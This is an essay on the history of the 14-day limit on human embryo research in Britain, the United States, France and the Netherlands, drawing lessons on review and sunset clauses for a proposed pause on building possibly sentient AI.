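# The 14-day limit on embryo research and what its revision suggests for a pause on sentient AI

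## What the 14-day limit is and why it is compared with a pause on sentient AI

The 14-day limit on embryo research forbids keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes first. The primitive streak is a line of cells that forms at about day 14 or 15 and marks the head-to-tail axis of the future body. Many scientists and officials call the limit the 14-day rule.

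The 14-day limit comes from the reports of two advisory bodies, an American ethics board in 1979 and a British committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1984. The Warnock Committee held that an embryo has a special status, meaning that it should have some legal protection but less than a born person. Britain wrote the limit into law in 1990. Most countries that permit embryo research now stop it at 14 days, according to *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body.

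Legislators are still adopting the 14-day limit. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, which had been illegal. The new law allows them to keep the embryos for at most 14 days, according to the news site Infobae (*Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos*, 2026). But the limit is under more pressure than at any time since 1990, because embryos now survive longer in the dish than they did when Warnock's committee met.

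### The first four weeks

Biologists call a developing human an embryo for the first eight weeks after fertilisation and a fetus from then until birth. The fertilised egg first divides after about 24 hours. By 72 hours it is a cluster of around sixteen cells, according to *The Periconceptional Environment and Cardiovascular Disease*, a review of early development. On day 5 or 6 it becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells. The outer layer will form much of the placenta, and some of the cells inside will become the body. Fertility clinics routinely culture embryos to this stage, which means keeping them alive and developing in a dish.

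The embryo then implants, attaching to the lining of the uterus and burrowing in. The Nuffield Council dates the start of implantation to day 6 or 7, while the review of early development dates it to days 7 to 9. Embryos are much harder to culture from this stage because the dish has to replace the uterus. A few research groups have kept human embryos developing for 12 or 13 days without any maternal tissue, though not every aspect of normal development was reproduced.

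During the second week, the cells that will form the body lie in a flat disc, which can still split and produce identical twins. That possibility ends at roughly the time the primitive streak appears. Ethicists call this change individuation, because from then on there is one definite individual.

The streak starts at the future tail end of a disc less than half a millimetre long and lengthens until it covers about half of the disc. Cells move through it and form three layers, from which all the organs develop. This process, gastrulation, runs from about day 14 to day 21. Its beginning is hard to identify because few human embryos of this age exist in collections and the earliest signs of a streak are difficult to make out from shape alone. *Recent advances in understanding cell types during human gastrulation* (Tyser and Srinivas, 2022) describes embryologists looking at the same preserved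 specimens and disagreeing about whether a streak was there.

The nervous system starts to form later still. *Spina Bifida*, a medical review, places the formation of the neural tube, the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, between days 17 and 28. A flat plate of cells folds and its edges fuse, starting in the middle and moving towards both ends. The front end closes at around day 25 and the rear at around day 27, according to *Organoids as a new model system to study neural tube defects*. An embryo therefore has no nervous tissue at day 14, and by day 28 it has a closed tube but nothing that resembles a working brain.

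If feeling depends on the cortex (the brain's outer layer), it begins much later. According to *Fetal Brain Development*, the two halves of the brain separate within the first six weeks, and only afterwards do nerve cells multiply, move into place and form a cortex. Many neuroscientists think pain requires connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, which are usually estimated to form around the 24th week of pregnancy. Some researchers argue for a considerably earlier date. Even on their view, the 14-day limit falls weeks before an embryo or fetus could feel anything, and on the usual view it falls months before.

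### What the limit forbids, exactly

The British version of the limit has the longest history in law. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may keep or use an embryo outside the body for research without a licence, and no licence can authorise "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak". Under a separate subsection, the streak counts as having appeared by the end of fourteen days at the latest, whether or not anyone has seen it.

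Research must stop when the primitive streak appears or at the end of the fourteenth day, whichever comes first. If a streak becomes visible on the twelfth day, for example, the research must stop that day. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics remarked in *Human Embryo Culture* (2017) that the provision is strictly a primitive streak rule, not a 14-day rule, because Parliament prohibited research past the appearance of the streak and the 14 days are a backstop.

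In practice, enforcement relies mainly on the 14-day count, which an inspector can check in a laboratory's records. To decide whether the primitive streak has begun to form, the inspector would need to look at the embryo and make the kind of judgement on which embryologists have disagreed.

The 14-day period counts the day on which the making of the embryo began as its first day. Embryologists usually call that day 0, so the legal period runs out at the end of their day 13. Time in storage does not count. An embryo that a clinic froze at the end of its fifth day has nine days left when a researcher thaws it, even after ten years in the freezer.

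Parliament has amended this subsection once. The fourteen days originally ran from "the day when the gametes are mixed", gametes being eggs and sperm. A 2008 act kept the fourteen-day limit but replaced those words with the more general phrase about the process of creating the embryo, which also covers embryos created without fertilisation, for instance by cloning.

The British limit covers live human embryos outside the body, so it does not apply to pregnancy. A separate section of the Act sets the same limit for human admixed embryos, which combine human and animal genetic material. Britain has no specific law for embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells and which resemble early embryos to varying degrees. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates research on real embryos. It grants research licences only for projects that serve one of eight purposes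 in the law, such as treating infertility or learning how embryos develop. Applicants must also show that their records will let an auditor confirm when each culture ended. Culturing an embryo past the limit is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

### Law, funding condition, guideline

The same fourteen days can have quite different force, depending on who imposes them.

The British and Dutch limits are laws, so they bind everyone in each country, whoever pays for the work, and only its legislature can change them.

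A funding condition applies only to researchers who accept the money. The American board of 1979 was advising a government department on which research to support, and a rule of that sort does not apply to privately funded laboratories. A funder can also change its conditions without a vote in parliament.

Professional guidelines are standards that scientists set for one another. Their force depends on whether universities, journals and funders insist on them. The best-known guidelines in this field are those of the International Society for Stem Cell Research. In 2021 the society replaced the fixed 14-day limit in its guidelines with case-by-case review.

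That decision removed the 14-day limit from the society's guidelines, but the limit remains in British law. A researcher in London who grew an embryo to day 15 would still be committing a crime, even if a review committee had approved the work under those guidelines. Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA has since recommended that the government extend the limit, but the recommendation does not itself change the law. When the Nuffield Council updated the web page for its *Public dialogue* on the subject in December 2026, the page still gave the British limit as 14 days and described three possible futures for it.

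### Four ways of writing a limit

Anyone who drafts a limit has to decide how precisely to state it and whether to say anything about its end. Four terms help describe these choices, and the examples come from an imaginary town council that wants to stop night flights at its airport.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-line limit | A limit that people can check without judgement, such as a number of days | "No aircraft may take off between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m." |
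| Review clause | A provision that obliges someone to re-examine a rule at a set time, while the rule stays in force | "The council must reconsider this ban by 2031; until it decides otherwise, the ban continues." |
| Sunset clause | A provision under which a rule lapses at a set time unless someone renews it | "This ban ends on 31 December 2031 unless the council votes to extend it." |
| Trigger clause | A provision that opens a review when a stated event occurs, not on a date | "If an aircraft quieter than 50 decibels comes into service, the council must reconsider this ban within six months." |

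The clauses differ in what happens if the council does nothing. Under a review clause, the ban continues even if the council misses its deadline. Under a sunset clause, the ban expires, so its opponents need only prevent a vote to renew it. A trigger clause has no effect until somebody notices the specified event, and people may dispute whether it has happened. The council could also combine them by setting a fixed date for review and moving it forward if the quiet aircraft arrives.

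The British embryo limit is a clear case of the first kind. The section of the law that contains it sets the number of days and how to count them, but no date or event that would require a review. Some other countries included review dates in their embryo laws.

### A pause on sentient AI

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A pause on sentient AI would be a temporary ban on building AI systems that are, or might be, sentient. Its advocates worry that developers could create systems that suffer, and copy them in enormous numbers, before anyone could reliably tell. They ask for a pause rather than a permanent ban because much of their case rests on what researchers don't yet know. There is no agreed test for sentience in a machine, and if researchers found one, or learned how to build systems that certainly lack sentience, the reason for the ban would weaken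 or disappear. The pause therefore needs a way to end. Without one, it would be a permanent ban in practice, which governments may be unwilling to sign up to. If it expired on a fixed date, that date might arrive before anyone had learned more.

The 14-day limit is compared with a pause on sentient AI because both restrain research for the sake of something whose moral standing people dispute, and because the people who wrote the limit could not know what science would later make possible. In 1990 no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive for nearly fourteen days, so the limit had little effect on research until around 2016.

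People disagree about whether the 14-day limit on embryo research should be open to revision. The Nuffield Council, in its companion briefing on ethics, reports one view that the limit works as a "fence", a place to stop, examine what has changed and decide deliberately whether to go further. Others fear that if legislators move the limit once, the next extension will be harder to refuse, and that even a few extra days could persuade the public that the original promise meant little. Advocates of a pause on sentient AI would face both arguments as soon as they proposed a date or a condition for ending it.

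Embryo research has had a limit of this sort for more than forty years, and people have openly argued about moving it for several of them. What does its history show about how to write another fixed limit?

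## 1978 to 1990: how fourteen days was chosen and made law

In July 1978, at a hospital in Oldham, England, Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first child born from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and then transfer the embryo to the uterus. The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe, whose work led to the birth, had been fertilising human eggs in dishes for about eight years. The birth proved that an embryo from a dish could become a child. It also drew attention to the embryos that nobody would transfer, and to whether scientists could experiment on them and for how long.

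### The American board of 1979

The Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare answered first. The US government had made no new grants for IVF research since August 1975, according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*. The department's rules barred new grants until the board had advised on whether such research was ethically acceptable. Vanderbilt University applied for a grant in 1977, and the board agreed in May 1978 to review the application. After the birth in Oldham, the department's secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the board to consider IVF as a whole.

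The Ethics Advisory Board had thirteen members, most of them doctors, academics or lawyers. It held eleven public hearings, received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions, and published its conclusions in May 1979 in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*.

The scholars who advised them disagreed about what an embryo is owed. Leon Kass saw no break in development after fertilisation and concluded that nobody should create embryos for research or perform invasive experiments on existing ones. The theologian Charles Curran thought that truly human life was present two to three weeks after conception, or shortly after implantation, and that experiments beyond that point were indefensible. The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz thought that sentience was what mattered. Embryos acquire it much later, but he would still have drawn the line early, near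 the point where cells begin to differentiate.

The board decided that the human embryo deserves "profound respect", though not necessarily the full legal and moral rights of a person. It also considered how many embryos die in ordinary reproduction, citing one study's estimate that only 37% of fertilised eggs survive to birth. It judged IVF research ethically acceptable under certain conditions, and explained that "acceptable" meant defensible but still open to legitimate dispute.

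One of those conditions was that no researcher could keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond the stage at which implantation is normally complete, which the board put at 14 days after fertilisation. The board gave no separate argument for this condition in its conclusions. It probably did not need one, because nobody could yet culture a human embryo past the blastocyst stage, so the limit ruled out no research that was then possible. According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, fourteen days seemed more than enough at the time.

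The board could not make law, but it offered its conditions as guidance to the local committees that review research, including research without federal money. The board lapsed soon afterwards, and the limit might have been forgotten if a British committee had not also arrived at fourteen days.

### The Warnock Committee and its evidence

The British government set up its own inquiry in July 1982 and chose Mary Warnock, a philosopher and former headmistress, to chair it. Six of the sixteen members were doctors. The others included lawyers, social workers, a theologian and the chairman of a Welsh health authority. Only one member, Anne McLaren, specialised in early development. In 1958 she and John Biggers had grown mouse embryos in the laboratory and transferred them to females, which gave birth to healthy young.

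In July 1984 ministers published the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock Report. Nearly 300 organisations and specialists had sent evidence, including the Royal Society, the Mothers' Union and the Science Fiction Foundation, and the public had sent 695 letters and submissions. But the committee regretted not hearing from a wider range of minority groups.

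The government never published the evidence. The legal scholar Natasha Hammond-Browning read what the organisations had sent, mostly during a week in the parliamentary archives in 2005. In Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, she counted 97 submissions that bore on embryo research:

| Position on embryo research | Submissions |
|---|---|
| In favour | 33 |
| Against | 36 |
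| Unclear or no opinion | 28 |

When she went back in 2014, the library could not find most of the papers, so other historians may not be able to check her count.

Secular bodies as well as churches opposed embryo research. The Royal College of General Practitioners called experiments on embryos unethical, partly because an embryo cannot consent, and the law faculty at Southampton wanted Parliament to prohibit them. The committee eventually concluded that an embryo has some claim to protection, but that benefits to others can outweigh it. Hammond-Browning found only one submission that clearly set out the gradualist form of this idea. It came from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, which argued that an embryo's value rises gradually between conception and birth, so research could be justified at the very earliest stages.

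The committee therefore did not decide by counting submissions. Its members weighed the benefits of research, but Warnock's foreword rejected the idea that weighing benefits against harms could settle whether a procedure was right. She wrote that people generally wanted "some limits fixed" and that a society without any would have no moral scruples. Hammond-Browning's description of the committee's approach as broadly utilitarian, meaning that it judged actions by their consequences, is thus only partly right. The committee was looking for a limit that people with different moral views could accept, even if few of them would have chosen it.

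### The other places to draw the line

Witnesses proposed several limits, each based on a view about what matters in an embryo. The days in this table are the committee's own estimates.

| Proposed limit | Days after fertilisation | Who proposed it, or why |
|---|---|---|
| No research | 0 | Those who hold that an embryo has the same status as a child |
| Start of implantation | About 6 | Some of the groups that sent evidence |
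| End of implantation | 11 to 13 | The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians, among others |
| Fourteen days | 14 | The British Medical Association |
| First development of the nervous system | 17 | The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| Neural tube begins to close | 22 to 23 | Those who hold that only the capacity for pain matters |
| Nervous system begins to function | Unknown, but much later | The same argument, applied less cautiously |

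The last two come from what the committee called the strictly utilitarian view. On this view, nothing that happens to an embryo counts as a harm if it cannot feel pain, so research may continue until it might feel something. Nobody in 1984 knew when the nervous system began to work, so those who took this view suggested stopping a few days before the earliest time it might, which would have given a limit of roughly three weeks.

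### The argument for fourteen days

The committee's reasoning is spread over several pages of its chapter on research. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Science alone cannot settle when a person begins to exist, because the answer mixes facts with moral judgements. The committee therefore asked a different question, which was how people ought to treat an embryo.
2. The embryo of the human species should have a special status, with some protection in law.
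3. Protection of this kind can give way to a good enough reason. Treatments for infertility had depended on embryo research, and better ones would too. Scientists could therefore use embryos, but only under licence and only if they could not get the same result from animals or in some other way.
4. Research also needs a time limit. Development is continuous and has no stage that is more important than the rest, but the public needs the reassurance of a precise decision.
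5. The primitive streak is one reference point, because it "marks the beginning of individual development of the embryo". Most authorities put it at about fifteen days, so the limit should come earlier. The committee chose fourteen.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which the committee explained in only a few sentences. Its reason for treating the streak as the mark of an individual comes earlier in the chapter, where it noted that identical twins cannot arise after this stage. Before then, an embryo may still become two people, so it is hard to say that a particular person already exists.

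This only partly answers the main objection to research, which was that every embryo is a potential human being. An embryo that might become twins still has the potential to become at least one person, and someone who cares about that potential has no obvious reason to care less because the number is unsettled. Like the committee, Kass had held in 1979 that development after fertilisation is continuous. He concluded that there was no defensible place to stop protecting the embryo, while the committee concluded that someone would have to choose one.

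The limit falls before the nervous system starts to form, which is often given as a further reason for choosing it. The committee described the argument about pain but did not rely on it when explaining its choice. By the committee's figures, the neural groove, the first sign of a nervous system, appears three days after the limit, and the neural tube begins to close eight or nine days after it. This gap still helped, because people who cared only about suffering could accept the limit as more cautious than necessary. The committee also pointed out that its choice fitted the views of those who wanted to stop at the end of implantation. Groups that disagreed about why embryos matter could therefore accept the same limit.

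A limit set in days also suited the licensing system the committee had in mind. Applicants would state in advance how many days they would keep the embryos, and inspectors would check the records. The committee wanted exceeding the limit to be a crime, and researchers who could go to prison for it needed to know exactly what the limit was.

### What biology supplied and what the committee decided

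The approximate dates of implantation, the last possible twinning, the primitive streak and the neural groove came from biology. Biological evidence could not establish that there should be a limit at all, or that individuality matters more than implantation or the first nerve cells, so the committee had to decide both. It also chose to express the limit as a number of days, so that research would stop before the streak appeared.

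*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, by the Cambridge sociologist Sarah Franklin, draws on interviews and newly opened archives to date the choice of the streak to a meeting on 9 November 1983. The sixteen people who made the decision were sixteen months into their work. A later book, *The 14 day rule and human embryo research* (Franklin and Jackson, 2024), argues that the limit lasted partly because its designers paid attention to what the public expected as well as to the science.

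Comparing the two committees makes it easier to see that fourteen days was partly a choice. The American board tied the limit to the end of implantation, which the British committee thought came earlier, on day 11 to 13. The British committee tied it instead to the primitive streak, which appears on about day 15. The committee did not mention the American board in its chapter on research.

Warnock later said that the number was partly arbitrary but not random, which seems fair. The committee could have chosen thirteen days, or agreed with the obstetricians on seventeen, and defended either about as well. It could not have defended forty, because none of its reasons supported a limit that late. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* states that fourteen days "was not chosen arbitrarily", because both reports gave specific reasons. This is closer to Warnock's description than it sounds,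 since those reasons narrowed the choice to a period of a few days and somebody still had to choose a day within it.

### The members who disagreed

Seven of the sixteen members dissented from some part of the recommendations on embryo research, and they did so in two groups.

Three of them, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, opposed all experiments on embryos. They agreed with their colleagues that an embryo has a special status but disagreed about what follows from it. They thought this status came from the embryo's potential, so it was wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. They would have allowed doctors to freeze surplus embryos for a later pregnancy or to let them die. They also denied that a ban would stop progress in treating infertility, pointing out that surgeons had improved heart transplants without ever operating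 on a patient they meant to sacrifice for knowledge.

This group also predicted that permitting some research would create demand for more, and that "limitations on the time and type of research would be eroded". They wrote that people were already asking for research beyond the fourteenth day. The dissenters thought a compromise would not hold because its limits would always look negotiable to the people bound by them.

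The second group, Scott Baker, Anthony Dyson, Mrs N. L. Edwards and Wendy Greengross, accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but objected to creating embryos for research. They thought that creating an embryo and allowing it no chance of implantation was inconsistent with giving it any special status. They saw using a leftover embryo as different, because doctors had created it to help a couple have a child.

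Their colleagues answered that neither kind of embryo would ever reach a uterus, so its origin made no difference. They also pointed out that studying fertilisation inevitably produces some embryos, and that those left over from treatment make poor research material because doctors usually transfer the best ones to the patient. The majority on this point was nine to seven. The same issue divided the Dutch Senate almost evenly in November 2026.

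None of the dissenters argued for a different number of days. Thirteen members accepted some research up to the fourteenth day, and the other three wanted none.

### From the report to the Act

When the House of Lords debated the report on 31 October 1984, the minister opening the debate spoke of both wonder and disquiet at what had followed from the 1978 birth, according to Hansard. Disquiet was stronger in the Commons. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who then sat as an Ulster Unionist, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have stopped all experiments on IVF embryos. In February 1985 MPs supported it by 238 votes to 66.

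Hammond-Browning takes the vote as a sign that much of society, or at least its representatives, found the committee's proposals abhorrent. The margin was large, but fewer than half of all MPs voted, and opponents of such bills often stay away and rely on delay to block them. Powell's bill later failed because it ran out of time.

Research meanwhile continued without binding regulation. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary body to license it. The Royal College had asked for a seventeen-day limit, but it helped to enforce fourteen days through this body. Scientists could then tell MPs that they were already obeying the rule they wanted Parliament to adopt. Also in 1985, researchers, doctors and patients founded Progress, the forerunner of the Progress Educational Trust, to campaign for embryo research.

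Supporters and opponents also argued about the term "pre-embryo", which some scientists began to use for the embryo before the primitive streak. The scientists' reason was that most of the cells at this stage go on to form the placenta and membranes, and the part that becomes the body only takes shape later. The Warnock Committee had itself distinguished the "embryo proper" from the rest, although it used the word embryo for everything from fertilisation onwards. Opponents replied that the new word was a way to make destroying embryos sound acceptable. They had a point, since knowing which cells form the placenta does not settle whether the whole embryo deserves protection. Parliament used "embryo" in the Act.

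Five years after Powell's victory, opinion in the Commons had reversed. Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay's history of the debate, attributes this to scientists forming a united front that politicians and the public increasingly trusted, while the religious opposition became divided. Medical news may also have helped. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London reported pregnancies from embryos it had tested for sex so that couples could avoid passing on inherited diseases. Six years earlier, the Warnock Committee had thought such tests would not be feasible "for some considerable time".

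The government drafted the bill with two alternatives, one banning embryo research and one permitting it within limits. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, described the bill as the most important any government had brought forward in two decades. On 23 April 1990 MPs, free to vote according to conscience, chose to permit research within limits by 364 votes to 193. The bill became law on 1 November 1990 as the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*.

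MPs chose between banning embryo research and allowing it for up to fourteen days. A majority preferred limited research to a ban, but nobody asked MPs to compare fourteen days with seventeen or twenty-one, so the vote is little evidence of how many thought fourteen was the right number.

Parliament also changed the committee's wording. The committee had recommended a limit of fourteen days after fertilisation and had cited the primitive streak only as its reason. Parliament made the appearance of the streak the limit, with fourteen days as the latest it could fall. Anyone who proposes a longer limit therefore has to replace a biological landmark as well as a number.

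### Who can change the limit

The Warnock Committee did not recommend reviewing the 14-day limit, although it did recommend other reviews. Clinics were to review stored eggs, sperm and embryos every five years. The licensing body was to keep new techniques under constant review, and the committee expected it to revise its guidance on unacceptable research from time to time as science and public attitudes changed. The members also warned that science and opinion "may advance with startling rapidity" and that the law could intervene too fast.

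They gave no reason for leaving the fourteen days out, but their chapter on future developments suggests one. There they noted that ectogenesis, which means growing a baby entirely outside the body, caused great anxiety. They responded that the technique was too far off for them to predict, and that growing an embryo past fourteen days would be a crime. This suggests that the limit was partly meant to reassure people, which would have been harder if it came with a date for reconsidering it. In 1984 there was also no practical reason to reconsider it, since no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for anything close to fourteen days.

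The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* does not require a review of the limit either. Its closest provision is a general duty on the regulator, the HFEA, to keep information about embryos under review and to advise the health secretary when asked. This does not oblige the HFEA, ministers or Parliament to ask whether fourteen days is still right.

The 1990 Act let ministers change some rules by regulation, a quicker procedure in which Parliament approves or rejects a text without amending it. Ministers could use regulations to lengthen the storage period for frozen embryos, add to the list of permitted research purposes, or forbid further uses of embryos. They could not use them to lengthen the fourteen-day limit. That requires a new bill, which both Houses must pass. A backbencher can introduce one, but with much less parliamentary time and support than the government has.

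The Act came six years after the Warnock Report, even though the government wanted legislation and the public was already paying attention. Any later government that wanted to move the limit would have to reopen the whole argument about embryos, and the law would never require it to do so.

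## 1990 to 2015: the limit spreads, and some countries write review dates into their embryo laws

Spain already had a fourteen-day limit when the British Act passed, under a 1988 law on assisted reproduction. Sweden followed in 1991 and Denmark in 1997. The limit spread faster after 1998, when a team at the University of Wisconsin grew the first lines of human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The team obtained them by taking apart blastocysts, so governments that had never regulated embryo research had to decide whether to allow it. The Netherlands and Australia passed laws with a fourteen-day limit in 2002, Belgium and South Africa in 2003, and Canada in 2004. China included the same limit in national guidelines in 2003.

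A survey of 22 countries that do a great deal of research found that 17 permitted research on human embryos, and 12 of those had the 14-day limit. The bioethicists Soni and Baylis cite the survey in *Human Embryo Research Beyond 14 Days* (2021), written for the Hastings Center, an American research institute.

The limit probably spread so easily because stem cell scientists needed embryos for only five or six days. A government could adopt a limit that sounded strict and came with published reasons without stopping any project that researchers were planning. The number of countries that adopted it is therefore weak evidence that fourteen days is the right place to stop, because most of them copied the number when nobody in their own laboratories had a reason to contest it.

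Switzerland stopped research at seven days, while Germany and Italy prohibited destructive research on embryos altogether. Countries that chose a 14-day limit worded it differently. Canadian law forbids keeping an embryo outside the body "after the 14th day of its development following fertilization or creation" and doesn't mention the primitive streak. British law counts the day the making of the embryo began as day one, so the Canadian wording may allow one more day.

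### Britain revises its law without a review date

The British Act did not require a review, but Parliament revised the law anyway. In 2001 ministers added three research purposes by regulation, so that scientists could study embryonic stem cells and serious diseases. The government consulted the public in 2005, published its proposals in 2006, and then introduced the bill that became the 2008 Act.

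MPs argued mainly about embryos that combine human and animal material, and on 19 May 2008 they voted 336 to 176 against banning them. The 14-day limit stayed in the law with little argument, since researchers had no practical use for a longer one. Britain shows that a country can revise its embryo law repeatedly without a review clause if its government wants to and has parliamentary time. The government had both in 2008, partly because scientists were pressing for permission to do things the 1990 Act had not foreseen.

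### The United States: a board that had ceased to exist

The United States was the first country to propose the 14-day limit, but it has no national law that sets one. A 1975 federal regulation ended up blocking research much more thoroughly than any limit in days. It barred the health department from funding IVF research until the Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it.

The board's charter and money ran out in September 1980, and no health secretary appointed a new one. The regulation stayed in force, so the department could not fund any IVF research. Vanderbilt University, whose application had started the board's work, never received its grant. In 1988 officials drafted a charter for a new board, but the administration that took office in January 1989 dropped the plan.

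The stalemate lasted until June 1993, when Congress removed the requirement. Opponents of embryo research got a thirteen-year ban on funding that nobody had voted for, because the regulation required a working board before any research could be funded but did not oblige anyone to maintain one. Meanwhile, American fertility clinics grew on private money.

In 1994 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, recommended paying for some embryo research, in most cases up to the fourteenth day. Congress responded by bringing back the ban in a different form, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which forbids federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The amendment has been part of the health department's annual spending laws since 1996. Each law covers one year, so the amendment works like a sunset clause with a very short period,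 and Congress has renewed it for three decades. Privately funded laboratories instead followed the guidelines of professional bodies, and the main guidelines included the 14-day limit until 2021, as the Hastings Center essay describes.

### France: a full review, late each time

One of France's first bioethics laws, from July 1994, covered organ donation, assisted reproduction and embryos. Parliament had to re-examine it within five years, after an evaluation by the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology. The office finished in early 1999, before the deadline, but the government did not introduce a bill until June 2001. The National Assembly first debated the bill in January 2002, elections then interrupted its passage, and it became law in August 2004, five years late.

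The 2004 law also required Parliament to examine it again within five years. Parliament passed the resulting law in July 2011, about two years late, and that law lengthened the interval to seven years. The next revision was therefore due in 2018, but the Assembly began debating it in September 2019 and finished in the summer of 2021. Because the clauses require Parliament only to examine the law, not to pass a new one, it may be fairer to count from the start of the debates. Even then, France missed all three deadlines by one to three years.

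The reviews did change the substance of the law. In 1994 France banned research that harmed embryos. In 2004 it kept the ban but let scientists apply for exceptions for five years from the implementing decree. The permission would expire unless Parliament renewed it, so inaction favoured the opponents of research. It ran out in February 2011, five months before Parliament passed the next law, which allowed exceptions without a time limit.

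In 2013, outside the review cycle, Parliament passed a law that replaced the ban and its exceptions with a system of permits. Scientists had wanted this change more than any other, and its passage showed both sides that a scheduled review doesn't stop a majority from acting earlier. The 2011 law had required public debates, called the États généraux, before any government reform of bioethics. Senators had proposed the 2013 bill, and opponents complained that this avoided the debates.

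The 2021 revision wrote a numerical limit, fourteen days, into French law for the first time. Creating embryos for research is still illegal, and a national agency issues researchers' permits, according to Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site.

France's 2021 law requires Parliament to examine it again within seven years, by August 2028. The national ethics committee opened a new round of public debates in early 2026. The country holds a presidential election in spring 2027, so Parliament is unlikely to take up a bill before then, and a fourth late revision is quite possible.

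### The Netherlands: a temporary ban that lasted 24 years

The Dutch Embryo Act, which came into force on 1 September 2002, set the fourteen-day limit and also banned the creation of embryos for research, so scientists could use only embryos left over from IVF. Parliament meant the ban on creating embryos to be temporary, but it gave the fourteen-day limit no end date.

The clearest account of what went wrong is the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2023), an explanatory memorandum that two members of the Dutch lower house wrote for their bill to end the ban. According to the memorandum, the legislators of 2002 made the ban temporary because they expected scientific developments that it would hold back and saw opinion shifting in neighbouring countries. The Act therefore required ministers to propose, within five years, a royal decree (a decision that ministers take and the monarch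 signs) setting the date on which the ban would lapse. The Act also contained rules that would take effect when the ban ended, including a list of the fields in which scientists could use specially created embryos.

Under the Dutch clause, the ban stayed in place until ministers acted. A true sunset clause would have ended it automatically on 1 September 2007.

The first official evaluation of the Dutch law, in 2006, found that both of the expected changes had happened and recommended lifting the ban. The cabinet replied that the picture was mixed, that the research was at an early stage, and that Dutch law was in the middle of the international range. It left the decision to its successor. The next coalition, which included two Christian parties, agreed to keep the ban for its whole term.

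That agreement conflicted with the government's own law, so the government changed the law. Staatsblad's *Wet van 6 november 2008 tot wijziging van de Embryowet* (2008), the act as printed in the official gazette, deletes the five-year deadline. Its preamble explains that the deadline expires on 1 September 2007 and that there is no intention to let the ban lapse. The gazette published the act on 11 December 2008, fifteen months after the deadline, and the act applied retroactively from the day of the deadline. The law still provided for the ban to lapse by decree, but nobody had to propose the decree any more.

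Over the next fifteen years, officials and researchers kept recommending an end to the ban:

- In 2012 a second evaluation advised lifting it. The health minister saw no developments that made this necessary but promised a study.
- In 2015 the study found that the ban was obstructing research on early development and on the safety of new fertility techniques.
- A government bill to relax the ban reached the Council of State, which advises on legislation, and the council gave its opinion in 2018. The lower house never voted on the bill.
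- In 2021 a third evaluation repeated the advice.

Opponents of the ban wrote the memorandum, so one would expect them to stress every ignored recommendation, but the 2008 act independently confirms the central point. The evaluations took place and the ban continued because nothing in the law made it depend on their findings. Governments also had a reason to avoid the subject, since Christian parties opposed to embryo research sat in most coalitions of the period.

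The deadlock ended through a bill that individual members of two liberal parties, D66 and the VVD, introduced in 2023. Under the coalition agreement in force when they wrote it, the cabinet would neither propose lifting the ban itself nor advise against a bill from the lower house.

The bill met strong resistance when the lower house discussed it in September 2025, and it needed an election to pass. Hart van Nederland's *Wetenschappers krijgen mogelijk groen licht voor het kweken van embryo’s* reported that voters had since removed one of the parties opposed to the bill, and that the Christian Democrats had become open to it under strict conditions. The house passed it on 16 December 2025 by 90 votes to 59, and the Senate followed on 10 November 2026 by a margin of three votes.

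The supporters' main argument was that embryos left over from IVF are three to five days old, too old for studying fertilisation or the first cell divisions. The memorandum adds that Dutch doctors had to rely on foreign research to judge whether new fertility techniques were safe. Opponents answered that the law would create human life in order to destroy it. In the Senate, Ilse Bezaan of the right-wing Party for Freedom called the proposal morally reprehensible and said that good alternatives existed, Aleteia reported. The government was funding one such alternative, embryo models, but the health minister told senators in the Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026) that the programme's budget ran only to 2027. The ministry had set aside no money for a follow-up, although scientists could apply for ordinary grants.

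The new law takes effect on a date that ministers will set by decree. It removes the ban and the rest of the 2002 clause. It also brings into force the rules on created embryos, which had been in the Act for 24 years without taking effect. Scientists may create embryos for research on infertility, reproductive techniques, inherited or congenital conditions and transplant medicine. A national committee must approve each project, and must refuse if the researchers could reach their aim with fewer embryos or a shorter culture time, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Gewijzigd voorstel van wet* (2025), the text the lower house sent to the Senate.

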